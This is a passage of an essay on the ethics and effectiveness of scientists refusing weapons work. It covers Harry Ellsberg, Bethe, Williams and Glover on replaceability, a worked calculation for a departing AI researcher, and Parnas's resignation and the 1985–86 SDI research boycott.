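Harry Ellsberg, who was less famous, apparently did refuse. He was a structural engineer who had designed the Ford factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, which built a bomber every hour during the war. He then became chief structural engineer for the expansion of the plutonium works at Hanford, his first job that paid really well. In *Building a Better Bomb* (2009), his son Daniel Ellsberg says Harry left the job because his firm wanted him to design a large plant to make material for the hydrogen bomb.

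Harry had not wanted to work on the atomic bomb either, but Einstein seemed to think the country needed it, and Harry could see the sense in having one against the Russians. He saw no sense in a weapon a thousand times more powerful. "These guys are crazy," he remembered telling his deputy. "They have an A-bomb, now they want an H-bomb." He also could not stand the thought of radioactive waste leaking and poisoning parts of his own country for thousands of years. When his son Daniel asked why he had felt so strongly, Harry said it was because Daniel, as a boy, had come home crying over John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and made him read it.

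Harry had no other job. He lived on savings and some consulting for almost a year. Then the company's head called to say it was dropping the contract, and offered him a better post with no bomb work. He stayed until he retired.

This story has only one source, and Harry told it in 1978, when he was 89. Daniel, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War, was by then a full-time campaigner against nuclear weapons and had reason to welcome the story, but he did question it. When Harry dated his resignation to late 1949, Daniel objected that this was before Truman's decision, when the whole subject was secret. Harry replied that somebody had to design the plant if the government was going to go ahead, and that he was the logical person to ask. That is plausible, though the date could still be wrong by some months. Harry got the figure of a thousand and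 the approximate half-life of plutonium right, which is some reassurance about his memory, but he could have learned both later.

As far as he knew, Harry Ellsberg was the only person who quit work on the Savannah River plant. The government built it anyway from someone else's drawings, and it produced material for American bombs. In that sense, at least, he was replaceable. He said he left because he didn't want to make an H-bomb, and knowing for certain that the plant would be built without him would not have changed that reason.

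### The argument step by step

Bethe's reason can be set out as an argument about any job that someone thinks it would be better for nobody to do:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same work, about as well and about as soon.
2. So the results will be about the same whether I refuse or not.
3. I have reason to refuse only if refusing makes the results better.
4. So I have no real reason to refuse, and if the job would benefit me or my family I may as well take it.

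Let A be the harm that follows if the scientist accepts and R the harm that follows if the scientist refuses. The benefit of refusing is A − R, which may be tiny even when A is enormous. People often misjudge this difference. Someone who leaves a terrible project may feel that they averted all of A, and someone who stays may feel that A − R is zero because A is so much larger than any difference one person could make.

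The first step is a prediction about a labour market and a set of colleagues, and the third is a moral claim about what can count as a reason. A person can accept either one and reject the other. Wiener accepted something close to the prediction but rejected the moral claim, while someone who cares only about results can accept the moral claim and still think the prediction is false for a particular job.

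Whether the forecast comes true also depends partly on how many people believe the argument. Suppose ten physicists could fill a post, and each would rather that nobody did. If each expects one of the others to accept, all ten will be willing to take it, and each will have predicted correctly. If they had all refused on principle, the forecast would have been false. This doesn't help a single physicist who can't influence the other nine, but it explains how a whole profession can end up doing work that most of its members regret.

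Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has consoled himself about his life's work with the same excuse, that someone else would have done it. In this argument, "someone else" may also be another country. Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Hans Bethe, 1986* (1986) summarises an interview in which Bethe said he believed the development of the atomic bomb had been inevitable. His claim is about whole projects and could be true even if particular scientists were very hard to replace.

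### George and the keener chemist

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, described a case in which refusing to do weapons research would probably make things worse. George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job, and poor health limits what he can do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such research. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George declines, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

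So A − R is negative here. George's refusal will leave his family worse off and will probably also produce more weapons. According to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever leads to the most well-being overall, he should obviously take the job. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that answer could possibly be right.

Williams didn't think a utilitarian who dislikes the answer could reverse it by pointing to further effects, such as George's misery in the job or the example he sets. George is not a public figure, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about such research. And if taking the job is right, then his guilt about it is irrational on utilitarian grounds, and it would be odd to let it decide the matter.

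Williams thought utilitarians had left out George's integrity. He meant something more like wholeness than honesty, the connection between a person, the commitments he has built his life around, and what he does. George's opposition to chemical warfare is one of those commitments. A utilitarian would have him treat it as one preference among everybody's, and drop it because other people's plans mean that doing so gives the best total outcome. Williams held that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and less so for what others do. If the keener chemist develops a new nerve gas, George could perhaps have prevented it, but the gas comes from the other man's project, not George's.

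This is the most direct reply to the moral claim in the replaceability argument, because it holds even if the forecast is perfect, but it is easy to overstate. Teaching notes from Pomona College (2021) stress that Williams objects to how utilitarianism reaches its answer about George, and does not say that the answer must be wrong. In his companion example, Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen prisoners from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, so enough lives can outweigh a person's responsibility for their own actions.

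Integrity also doesn't determine which commitments a person should have. A physicist who has built his life around defending his country acts with integrity when he builds its bombs, and Teller almost certainly had integrity in this sense. Williams gives George a reason not to abandon his convictions merely because someone else lacks them, but George still has to show that those convictions are right.

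### Glover on making no difference

Two years later another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, took up the excuse itself in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). The essay begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that if this were a good defence, hardly anything would be indefensible, since somebody can always be found to work even as a hired killer.

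Most of us would not take the excuse that someone else will do it seriously from a hired killer. But Glover thought that acts should be judged mainly by their consequences, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with the excuse. He therefore examined whether one person's refusal really makes no difference.

Glover first separated acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. Suppose a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit has plainly harmed somebody. The next week, feeling guilty, each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit thinks he has done no harm, although the villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, we should count each as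 a fraction of that harm, not as zero. He called this the principle of divisibility.

That argument refutes the claim that one scientist among thousands contributes nothing, but it does not yet address the objection that someone else will do the work. If another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers will lose their lunch whatever a reluctant bandit decides.

Glover also thought it was not enough to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that this question must include all the relevant facts about the act. It would then become what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take. The answer is that nothing would change, which was the original excuse for taking the job.

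Glover gave more weight to the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research instead, while the person who takes the job would probably not have chosen a career for its usefulness. His refusal may also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and it leaves him free to campaign against such work. If he campaigned against chemical weapons while making them, he would look like a hypocrite, however subtle his reasons.

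Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job and deliberately works as slowly as he can without being fired. In theory this is better than refusing, since it keeps a more energetic person out. But Glover doubted that anyone could live like that for long. A person who lies at work every day may find it hard to stop lying elsewhere, and may come to despise himself, which makes it harder to behave well in anything he does. Glover therefore counted George's feelings in the utilitarian sum, though Williams had dismissed them, because they affect what a person is able to do afterwards.

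Glover admitted that none of this guarantees that refusing is the better choice. He imagined an obscure scientist in nearly the same position as George, with a large family to support and almost no chance of any other job. For that scientist, the side effects might not be enough to justify refusing.

The remaining defence of refusal is what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Glover thought that following it risked letting other people come to harm so that one could avoid doing wrong oneself. In Jim's case, nineteen people who could have been saved would die. Glover suspected that the principle attracts us because we confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire someone who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think that he ought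 to have done it.

One can admire Rotblat, Harry Ellsberg or any of the other scientists in these cases without thinking that another person should do the same. Williams and Glover would often agree about what to do. They disagree when a replacement would be just as good or worse for the world, and in most real jobs somebody has to find out whether that is so.

### What happened when people were replaced

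Bethe's history of Los Alamos describes how one scientist was replaced after declining work. In 1944 Bethe wanted Teller to take charge of detailed calculations for the implosion bomb, but Teller was more interested in other ideas and declined. Partly because the division was short of people, the laboratory brought in members of the British team, including Rudolf Peierls and the "very hardworking" Klaus Fuchs, who did the work instead. Fuchs also passed plans of the bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was more or less a copy of it.

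Teller had no moral objection to the work, and Fuchs might have reached Los Alamos by some other route. But the example shows that a replacement can do a job "as well" as the original person and still change the outcome. The British team did the calculations perfectly well, but replacing Teller with Fuchs made a great deal of difference in most other respects, and nobody trying to fill the post could have known that it would.

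If people with scruples refuse weapons work, those who accept it will on average have fewer scruples, as Williams imagined. A laboratory that has lost all its doubters may be more dangerous than one with several, particularly if it ever has to decide whether to stop. This is the strongest argument for staying, and Bethe's hope of being a force for disarmament was a version of it. The argument is weaker if the doubters have no say in the decision, as Oppenheimer's committee discovered in January 1950.

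At the end of the war most senior scientists left Los Alamos to teach and do open research, and Bethe's old division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight. There were not enough equally good physicists ready to replace them. Bethe describes the laboratory of 1946 as very weak, and production of existing types of bomb also fell severely. The laboratory recovered over the next few years and had more than fifty theorists by 1954. Bethe says it could recruit them only because of the effort that had gone into training young scientists after the war. The scientists who had left Los Alamos helped with that training.

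#### Whether a refusal causes delay

A refusal might delay a project, since even a perfect substitute takes time to find, unless something else is already holding the project up. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, given at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Bethe said he did not think there had been any delay in developing the hydrogen bomb. When Truman approved it, there was "really no clear technical program that could be followed". The laboratory still needed an idea, and Ulam had his half of it while studying atomic bombs. It also needed better computers. The full calculations for Teller's original design were ready to run by December 1949, but no adequate machine existed until mid-1952.

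Bethe was defending Oppenheimer and Los Alamos against the charge that they had delayed the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to say that nobody could have gone faster. But Ulam's discovery that the old calculations were wrong is good evidence that Bethe was right.

If he was, refusing in 1949 probably delayed the programme very little, since there was not much for a first-rate theorist to do except find out that the design didn't work. From March 1951 there was a workable design and a great deal to calculate, and Bethe was exceptionally good at such calculations. Refusing would have been most likely to delay the programme at that stage, which is when he agreed to work on it.

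The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. A few extra months might have allowed an approach to Moscow, as Fermi and Rabi had wanted, or might have passed with nothing done while Soviet scientists continued their work.

#### Whether anyone follows

A refusal may also change what other people do. Daniel Ellsberg writes that Oppenheimer and James Conant, a fellow member of the advisory committee, considered resigning when Truman overruled them. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, persuaded them not to resign then, because resigning would draw public attention to their view that the president was endangering humanity. If this is accurate, a senior official thought two resignations could matter a good deal, even though the government could easily have replaced both advisers.

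Harry Ellsberg had no such fame. Some people at the firm knew why he had left and seemed to understand, but his son didn't hear about it for almost thirty years. Harry never learned why the firm dropped the contract, and there is no evidence that he was the reason. Glover made the same contrast, arguing that if someone like Bertrand Russell refuses to go along with everyone else, it may have enormous effects, but that most people attract far less interest.

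Sometimes one refusal makes the next one easier. Glover called this a spiral and compared it to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes others more likely to sell. He thought we usually can't predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. Someone deciding whether to leave should probably give this possibility some weight, but shouldn't count on it. Wilson's regret that nobody had left Los Alamos is weak evidence that one visible departure can matter to a person who is already uneasy.

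### A worked example

The effect of a researcher's departure depends on how quickly the company replaces her and how productive her replacement is. Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company produces 100 units of capabilities work a year. She leaves, and four months later the company replaces her with someone who produces 90.

In the first year the replacement works for eight months and produces 90 × 8/12 = 60 units. The company would have had 100, so it loses 40. In each later year it loses 10. More generally, if she produces a units a year and her replacement starts after a gap of m months and produces r units a year, the company loses a − r(12 − m)/12 in the first year and a − r in each later year. The replaceability argument is exactly right only if r equals a and m is zero.

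After five years the company has lost 80 of the 500 units she would have produced, or about a sixth of her contribution. If it employs a hundred researchers like her, it produces 10,000 units a year, so 80 units is about three days of its work. By Glover's principle of divisibility, those three days still matter, and they might matter a lot if the work really does lead towards a catastrophe.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

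| What changes | Lost in the first year | Lost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 10 |
| The replacement comes from a rival, which leaves the old post empty | 100 across both companies | 100 across both companies |
| Two similar colleagues leave with her, and the company replaces them in the same way | 120 | 30 |
| She moves to safety work | 40 | 10, with some safety work gained in both periods |

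**The replacement comes from a rival.** Her old company still loses 40 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. But the rival loses a researcher who was producing 90 units a year, so its output falls by 60 in the first year and 90 in each later year. The field loses everything she produced, because hiring within the field only moves people around. Her departure also harms the rival more than the company she left, which might reassure someone who thinks her own employer is the more careful of the two.

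The rival will normally hire somebody too. If it takes another four months to find a newcomer to the field who produces 80 units a year, the total loss falls to about 73 units in the first year and 20 in each later one. The long-run loss is then the difference between her output and that of the newcomer at the end of the chain. To estimate it, she would need to ask who will enter the field because she left it, rather than who will replace her in her job.

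If two colleagues follow her, the loss triples, provided they would otherwise have stayed. She can't know beforehand whether they will follow. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that both will, and that otherwise neither will, the expected loss is 48 units in the first year and 12 in each later year, only a little more than if she expects to go alone. The possibility of influencing others matters much more for someone hundreds of people are watching.

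**She moves to safety work.** The company loses the same amount of capabilities work as before. What she adds to safety depends on who would have had her new job. If nobody would have, and she is equally productive there, she adds 100 units a year. If the job would otherwise have gone to someone who produces 90, she adds only 10. People tend to apply the replaceability argument to the job they are leaving and forget to apply it to the one they are taking. Glover's scientist faces the same problem when he looks for useful research, though he can reduce it by choosing a neglected topic. She also cannot subtract units of capabilities work from units of safety work, because no one knows how much safety research makes up for a given amount of progress in capabilities.

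George's case fits the same formula. If the keener chemist produces 110 units a year to George's 100, and the laboratory needs four months to hire him, George's refusal leaves the laboratory about 27 units behind after the first year. The laboratory then makes up 10 units a year, and from three years and eight months after the refusal it is ahead of where it would have been with George. The time the post stays empty matters as much as the replacement's zeal, and AI systems that can do research themselves might shorten that time to almost nothing.

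## David Parnas and the scientists who refused missile-defence money, 1985–86

Bethe had expected someone else to do the work if he refused. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois tried to get the possible replacements to refuse too, by asking colleagues across the United States to turn down money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The SDI, which many people called Star Wars, was the government's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. That summer David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military software for years, resigned from a panel advising the programme because he thought nobody could ever trust its software.

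### A defence that depended on software

President Reagan proposed the programme in March 1983, when he asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* recounts that more than 50 scientists and other experts, led by the former NASA administrator James Fletcher, then spent several months on a research plan. According to the Reagan Library's *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* (2025), they studied technologies including sensors, beam weapons and "battle management", the computing and communications that would run the defence during an attack.

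Parnas joined a panel that later called itself the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes how an attack would unfold. A missile is fragile and easy to find for the several minutes after launch when its engines are burning. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. When they re-enter the atmosphere, the heavy warheads separate from the light decoys, but the defence may then have as little as 40 seconds left.

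Planners wanted at least one layer of weapons for each of these phases. Weapons that could hit a missile just after launch would have to be in orbit, where each platform could cover only about 2.5 per cent of the Earth. If all the missiles came from one place, nearly every platform would be out of range at first. The software would have to detect the attack, calculate the paths of thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon that could reach it, and check whether the shot had worked, with almost no time for people to step in.

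### Parnas joins the panel and leaves it

In May 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, invited Parnas to join its panel on computing for battle management. He was an American citizen with secret clearances who taught at the University of Victoria in Canada. The panel had nine members and paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987), Parnas recalled hearing that SDI was a way out of the arms race and would end people's fear of nuclear weapons. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays explaining why.

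Parnas had never opposed military research. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said that his first job for the US Navy, in 1971, was to review a new computer. He thought the design was incredibly inept and spent several years helping to get the project cancelled. He then worked part-time for the Naval Research Laboratory, where he led a project to rewrite the software that a fighter jet used to navigate and deliver its weapons. In the introduction to his published essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he pointed out that, unlike many other academic critics of SDI, he had not objected to defence work before. He based his conclusions on "characteristics peculiar to this particular effort".

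His views had become more political by the time of the interview in January 1987. He said that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, and that he wanted no more contracts with the US military because it would probably misuse even reasonable weapons. But he would not rule out working on weapons, since refusing might sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies. He described SDI as so ridiculous that it had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself". The interview is not good evidence that he held all these views when he resigned, although he may have kept his politics out of the essays to focus attention on the engineering.

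### Why nobody could trust the software

Parnas began with a difference between software and most other things engineers build. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a small change in its input can make it do something completely different. Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes hopeless as their number grows. For example, a program whose behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion combinations, and a computer trying a million a second would need nearly 13 days to test them all. With 80 conditions, it would need about 38 billion years.

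Programmers nevertheless produce plenty of useful software. Parnas said they do it by trial and error. They write a program without expecting it to be right, spend at least as long testing and correcting it, and release it when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy their managers. His case against SDI is that this process could not happen there:

1. To make nuclear weapons obsolete, the country would need to be extremely confident that the software would work the first time it was needed.
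2. Programmers could not specify in advance what it should do. Software for aiming weapons contains assumptions about the targets, and the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the battle.
3. They could not test it under realistic conditions, because only a nuclear attack would provide them.
4. They could not correct it in use. The navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter to fix problems, but this war would be over too soon for that.
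5. So nobody could ever have good reason to be confident in it.

The size of the system made each of these problems worse. It would be the largest software project anyone had attempted, and contractors would keep changing the sensors and weapons it had to control. It would also have to meet strict deadlines during an attack, although nobody could predict how many targets there would be or how many of its own computers would survive.

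Most of the remaining essays explain why new techniques would not help. Better programming methods reduce errors, but Parnas had learned from the fighter jet project that they work best for people who have already built something similar, and nobody had built anything like SDI. He had expected that project to take two to four years, and it was still going eight years later. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen were for programs well under 500 lines long. A proof would also show only that a program met its specification, and the specification for SDI might be wrong.

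Parnas was equally doubtful about artificial intelligence. At the time, many AI researchers built programs by asking human experts for their rules of thumb and adding a new rule whenever the old ones failed. He thought people understood the resulting programs poorly and could not predict their failures. Besides, no human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect another 20 years of research to change this. But his main conclusion was narrower than the newspaper's word "impossible" suggests. He argued that the software might work the first time by luck, but the government could not know beforehand that it would, so it could not safely give up its own nuclear weapons.

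John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disputed the stronger claim. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS*, McCarthy (1985) reported telling journalists that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task. That is true, but Parnas's objection was that the programmers would never get a proper chance to debug the missile-defence software.

The software problem was already public when Parnas resigned. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular publication to explain it. Parnas gave the criticism more authority because he had written this kind of software for the military and the programme had chosen him as an adviser. He could publish his reasons within months because they rested on general facts about software, whereas security officers had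 forbidden Rotblat to explain why he left.

### The Eastport Study Group's reply

The rest of the panel continued without him and reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible with technologies that "could be developed within the next several years".

The panel agreed with Parnas on many points and thanked him by name. It accepted that any program of this size would contain errors, that nobody could test the full system short of a war, and that neither AI nor mathematical proof would be enough to solve the problem. It also thought the designs that contractors had presented would not work. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and assumed they could add the software afterwards, at less than five per cent of the total cost.

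The panel wanted to redesign the defence so that it needed simpler software. Unlike a bank's computers, which must all agree about every transaction, weapons in orbit do not need to agree about everything. If two platforms fire at the same missile, the defence only wastes a shot. The panel found that close coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent in certain cases, such as avoiding these double shots. It proposed letting small groups of platforms act largely on their own information, under a central command.

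This would also make testing easier, because engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole would behave. The panel compared this approach to testing nuclear missiles. If one kind of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many would hit in a real war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's.

That comparison works only if the parts fail independently. Parnas had already written in his June essays that he knew of no software that coped well with failing components unless the failures were predictable, rare and independent, and the system had spare capacity and could tolerate a missed deadline. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

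Suppose a defence has three layers and each stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it. Of 1,000 warheads, 200 get past the first layer, 40 past the second and 8 past the third. Now suppose there is also a one in ten chance that all three layers share a mistake about Soviet decoys and stop nothing. On average, about 107 warheads then get through, more than thirteen times as many. These numbers are invented, but they show why an error shared by all the layers matters so much more than an error in just one. Tests would not reveal the shared mistake if they used only the decoys the designers expected.

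As partial protection against this, the panel recommended that several teams build separate simulators and check each other's results, and that the finished system run regular tests on simulated attacks. These measures would probably catch many ordinary programming errors. They would help less with Parnas's second step, because the people writing the simulators would have to guess what the enemy might do, just as the programmers did. The panel also mentioned the space shuttle, whose software had delayed launches but had never failed during the critical ascent. But the shuttle had made many flights, and engineers could learn from each one.

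The argument continued in print. Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, and Charles Seitz, who had put its report together, complained that Parnas and another critic, Lin, were pursuing their own concerns instead of responding to the report (Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*). Supporters of SDI continued to defend a decentralised design, and the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed spreading the software over many small computers in orbit and on the ground, so that one fault would be less likely to disable the whole system.

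Much of the disagreement was about what SDI was for. The panel did not expect early versions to give a "near-perfect" defence. It thought they would be useful mainly because Soviet planners could not be sure how many warheads would get through. A defence can create that doubt even if its owners don't trust it, so Parnas's argument is much weaker against this goal. But the goal was much more modest than the one Reagan had announced. Nobody ever built the system Reagan described, so Parnas's argument about it was never tested in practice.

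Parnas also lost influence over the panel by resigning. If he had stayed, the panel would have had to answer him in its meetings, and he might have persuaded it to reach a more cautious conclusion or to print his dissent. Instead, the panel continued without its strongest critic and told the government that the software was feasible. But newspapers quoted his letter widely, and a dissent at the back of a 72-page technical report would probably have had far fewer readers.

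### Taking the money anyway

In his last essay, Parnas responded to several people who agreed with him about the software but had told him that SDI should go ahead because it might pay for some good research. He asked whether this was honest, given that the public was paying because of the hope it had been offered, but did not press the point, saying he was no expert on moral questions. He argued instead that the Pentagon was a bad judge of research and wasted much of the money it spent on software. He added that every member of his panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

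By 1987 Parnas was blunter. He said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real had repeatedly told him, without embarrassment, that it was good for their laboratory or company. This resembles the replaceability argument. The scientist expects the government to spend the money whatever he does, and thinks he may as well spend some of it on something worthwhile.

David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, gave a reason for refusing even harmless research. He told Physics Today in 1985 that Congress would take every application for funds as a sign that scientists endorsed Reagan's "dangerous fantasy", and that no disclaimer could undo this. If he was right, even scientists who did useful work with the money would help SDI, because the programme gained from their names as well as their results.

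### The pledge

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, started the campaign at Cornell in May 1985, before Parnas resigned. In mid-June they began circulating a petition among the faculty. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at Illinois, and the two groups later combined their texts.

The signatories of the joint version, which the American Physical Society has reprinted in abridged form, called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. According to the original Cornell petition, SDI depended crucially on individual scientists taking part at every level of research. In the joint text the organisers put more weight on reputation, arguing that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a programme of doubtful scientific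 value while its backers sought support in Congress. The organisers hoped to persuade Congress and the public not to support SDI.

Few of the signers were working on SDI, so signing was a refusal to join it. The pledge did not bar signers from taking other military money or commit anyone to leave a job.

#### How many signed

By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed by the end of September.

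When the organisers announced their main results in May 1986, they had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, 6,500 people in all (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). They also said that majorities had signed in 59 physics "research departments", a category they had defined themselves. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* later gave a total of nearly 7,000 people in more than 110 departments, including computer science and chemistry as well as physics.

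People often quote the share of leading physicists who signed. Kogut said that 57 per cent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed, and that he had taken the ranking from the *Chronicle of Higher Education* (Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). In his own article he gave the figure as nearly 60 per cent of the "combined faculties", so the organisers had added all 20 departments together, and some departments may have had no majority. The figure covers only physics, which was probably the discipline most hostile to SDI, and it comes from campaigners who counted their own signatures.

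Even so, the share who signed is more informative than the total of 6,500, because thousands of names could be almost everyone in a field or a tiny fraction of it. Here we know roughly who could have signed, and more than half of them did.

A signature is still an imperfect measure of opinion, because some people sign to please colleagues and others never sign anything. So the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. The physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it.

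The pledge was stricter than most physicists' views. Many apparently disliked the programme but did not mind the research, which was the part universities would do. A physicist who thought research could show whether a defence was possible could consistently hold both views. The signatories thought the money would commit the country to something worse, or at least make it look as if scientists approved.

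### What the boycott changed

#### Recruitment

The boycott did not leave SDI short of applicants. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said it would have no impact "whatsoever" because most signers worked in fields that SDI did not need. SDI's spokesman, Colonel Leon DeLorme, told the Los Angeles Times that the division dealing with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 per cent of them.

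The office would have made about 300 grants from the 3,000 proposals it received. If each of the 3,700 faculty members who signed had also sent in one proposal, it would have had 6,700 proposals for the same 300 grants. The boycott would have had to remove more than nine in ten of the actual applicants before any grant went unclaimed. At most it changed who received the money and perhaps how good they were. The replaceability argument is at its strongest here, because there were enough other applicants to take every grant even when thousands of people refused together.

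Both men had an interest in playing the boycott down, but some independent evidence supports what they said. At Illinois the petition had won less support among engineers than among physicists. At Cornell the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, mostly people working on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, whose skills the programme could use. Gronlund herself admitted that plenty of people were still willing to work on it.

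#### Congress and the public

The organisers had a better chance of influencing Congress. Officials had been suggesting that scientists supported SDI, but the pledge made this hard to claim about physicists. A new pro-SDI group had about 90 scientists, half of them physicists, though its members included eminent people such as John Wheeler and a former director of Los Alamos.

It is much harder to show that the pledge changed any votes in Congress. Aides to three Democratic senators wrote a report on SDI in 1986 and concluded that nothing justified officials' talk of amazing progress. They based it on interviews with more than 75 people involved in SDI work, as Physics Today (1986) reported. Some of the most useful criticism Congress received therefore came from people inside the programme, who could not have supplied it if they had refused to take part.

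Public opinion hardly changed. In January 1985, before the campaign, 62 per cent of Americans polled by CBS News and the New York Times thought a Star Wars system could work. In November, 58 per cent did. A drop of four points is close to what two polls might show by chance.

#### The budget and the end of the programme

In the later 1980s Congress regularly gave SDI less than the administration asked for, but the programme's budget still grew for several years after the pledge. The boycott can't explain all of the shortfall, because Congress was also worried about the federal deficit and about breaking the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and would probably have cut the requests anyway. Our best guess is that the pledge made it a little easier for sceptical members to vote for cuts they already favoured.

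The technology was also disappointing. A panel of physicists concluded that scientists knew too little about beam weapons to judge whether they could work in a full defence (The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*). Then the Soviet Union, whose missiles the system was meant to stop, broke up in 1991. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles. The technical problems and the Soviet collapse are enough to explain this change without the pledge or Parnas's resignation.

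### Refusing together and refusing alone

The pledge made it much easier for each scientist to refuse. Rasetti had turned down a salary and a prominent post with hardly anyone to support him. A physicist at Illinois in 1985 could sign with most of his department, keep his job and go on applying for other grants. Many signers did theoretical work that SDI would never have paid for, so they gave up nothing. Signers did face some risk of retaliation, since Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told senators that he did not want research money going to people who publicly opposed the department's aims. Parnas had expected to lose his military contracts when he spoke out, but he kept them.

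Signing required little sacrifice, so one signature shows less about how strongly a person felt than a resignation does. The organisers made up for this by recruiting more than half of the country's leading physics professors, too many for officials to dismiss as eccentrics. Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said his office had taken note of the signatories' "strong feelings", though he thought only a small percentage of people in technical fields had signed.

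Parnas gave a detailed argument that other experts had to answer, and readers could follow the disagreement and judge it for themselves. The thousands of signatures showed how many people objected but not whether they had good reasons, and some of the physicists who signed knew little about software. His argument and their signatures supported each other, though neither Parnas nor the signatories had waited for the other to act.

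One person who leaves a programme may also be harder to replace than many people who would never have applied to it. Peter Hagelstein, the architect of an X-ray laser that had helped to inspire SDI, resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in 1986. According to The Scientist's *So They Say*, he sold his house, told the laboratory he had the flu and went into hiding. Whatever his reasons, the programme probably lost more relevant skill when he left than it did when several hundred people in other fields signed a pledge.

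A collective refusal can put pressure on people who disagree. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about restricting university research or pressing colleagues to refuse it. Some opponents at Cornell had at first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. A university vice-president believed they dropped the idea because letting political and moral views decide what people could study would set a dangerous precedent. Cornell instead required applicants for SDI money to state that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The pledge to refuse SDI money left each person formally free to decide, but a young physicist whose senior colleagues had nearly all signed may have felt pressure to sign.

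Refusing was harder for scientists in government and industrial laboratories, who usually had little control over where their funding came from. For some of them, signing the pledge might have amounted to promising to resign. In 1986 about a dozen scientists, including the physicists Philip Anderson and Pierre Hohenberg, sponsored a separate letter for them. Its signers asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but, like the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter, did not promise to stop working.

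## AI researchers who left over catastrophic risk, 2023–2026

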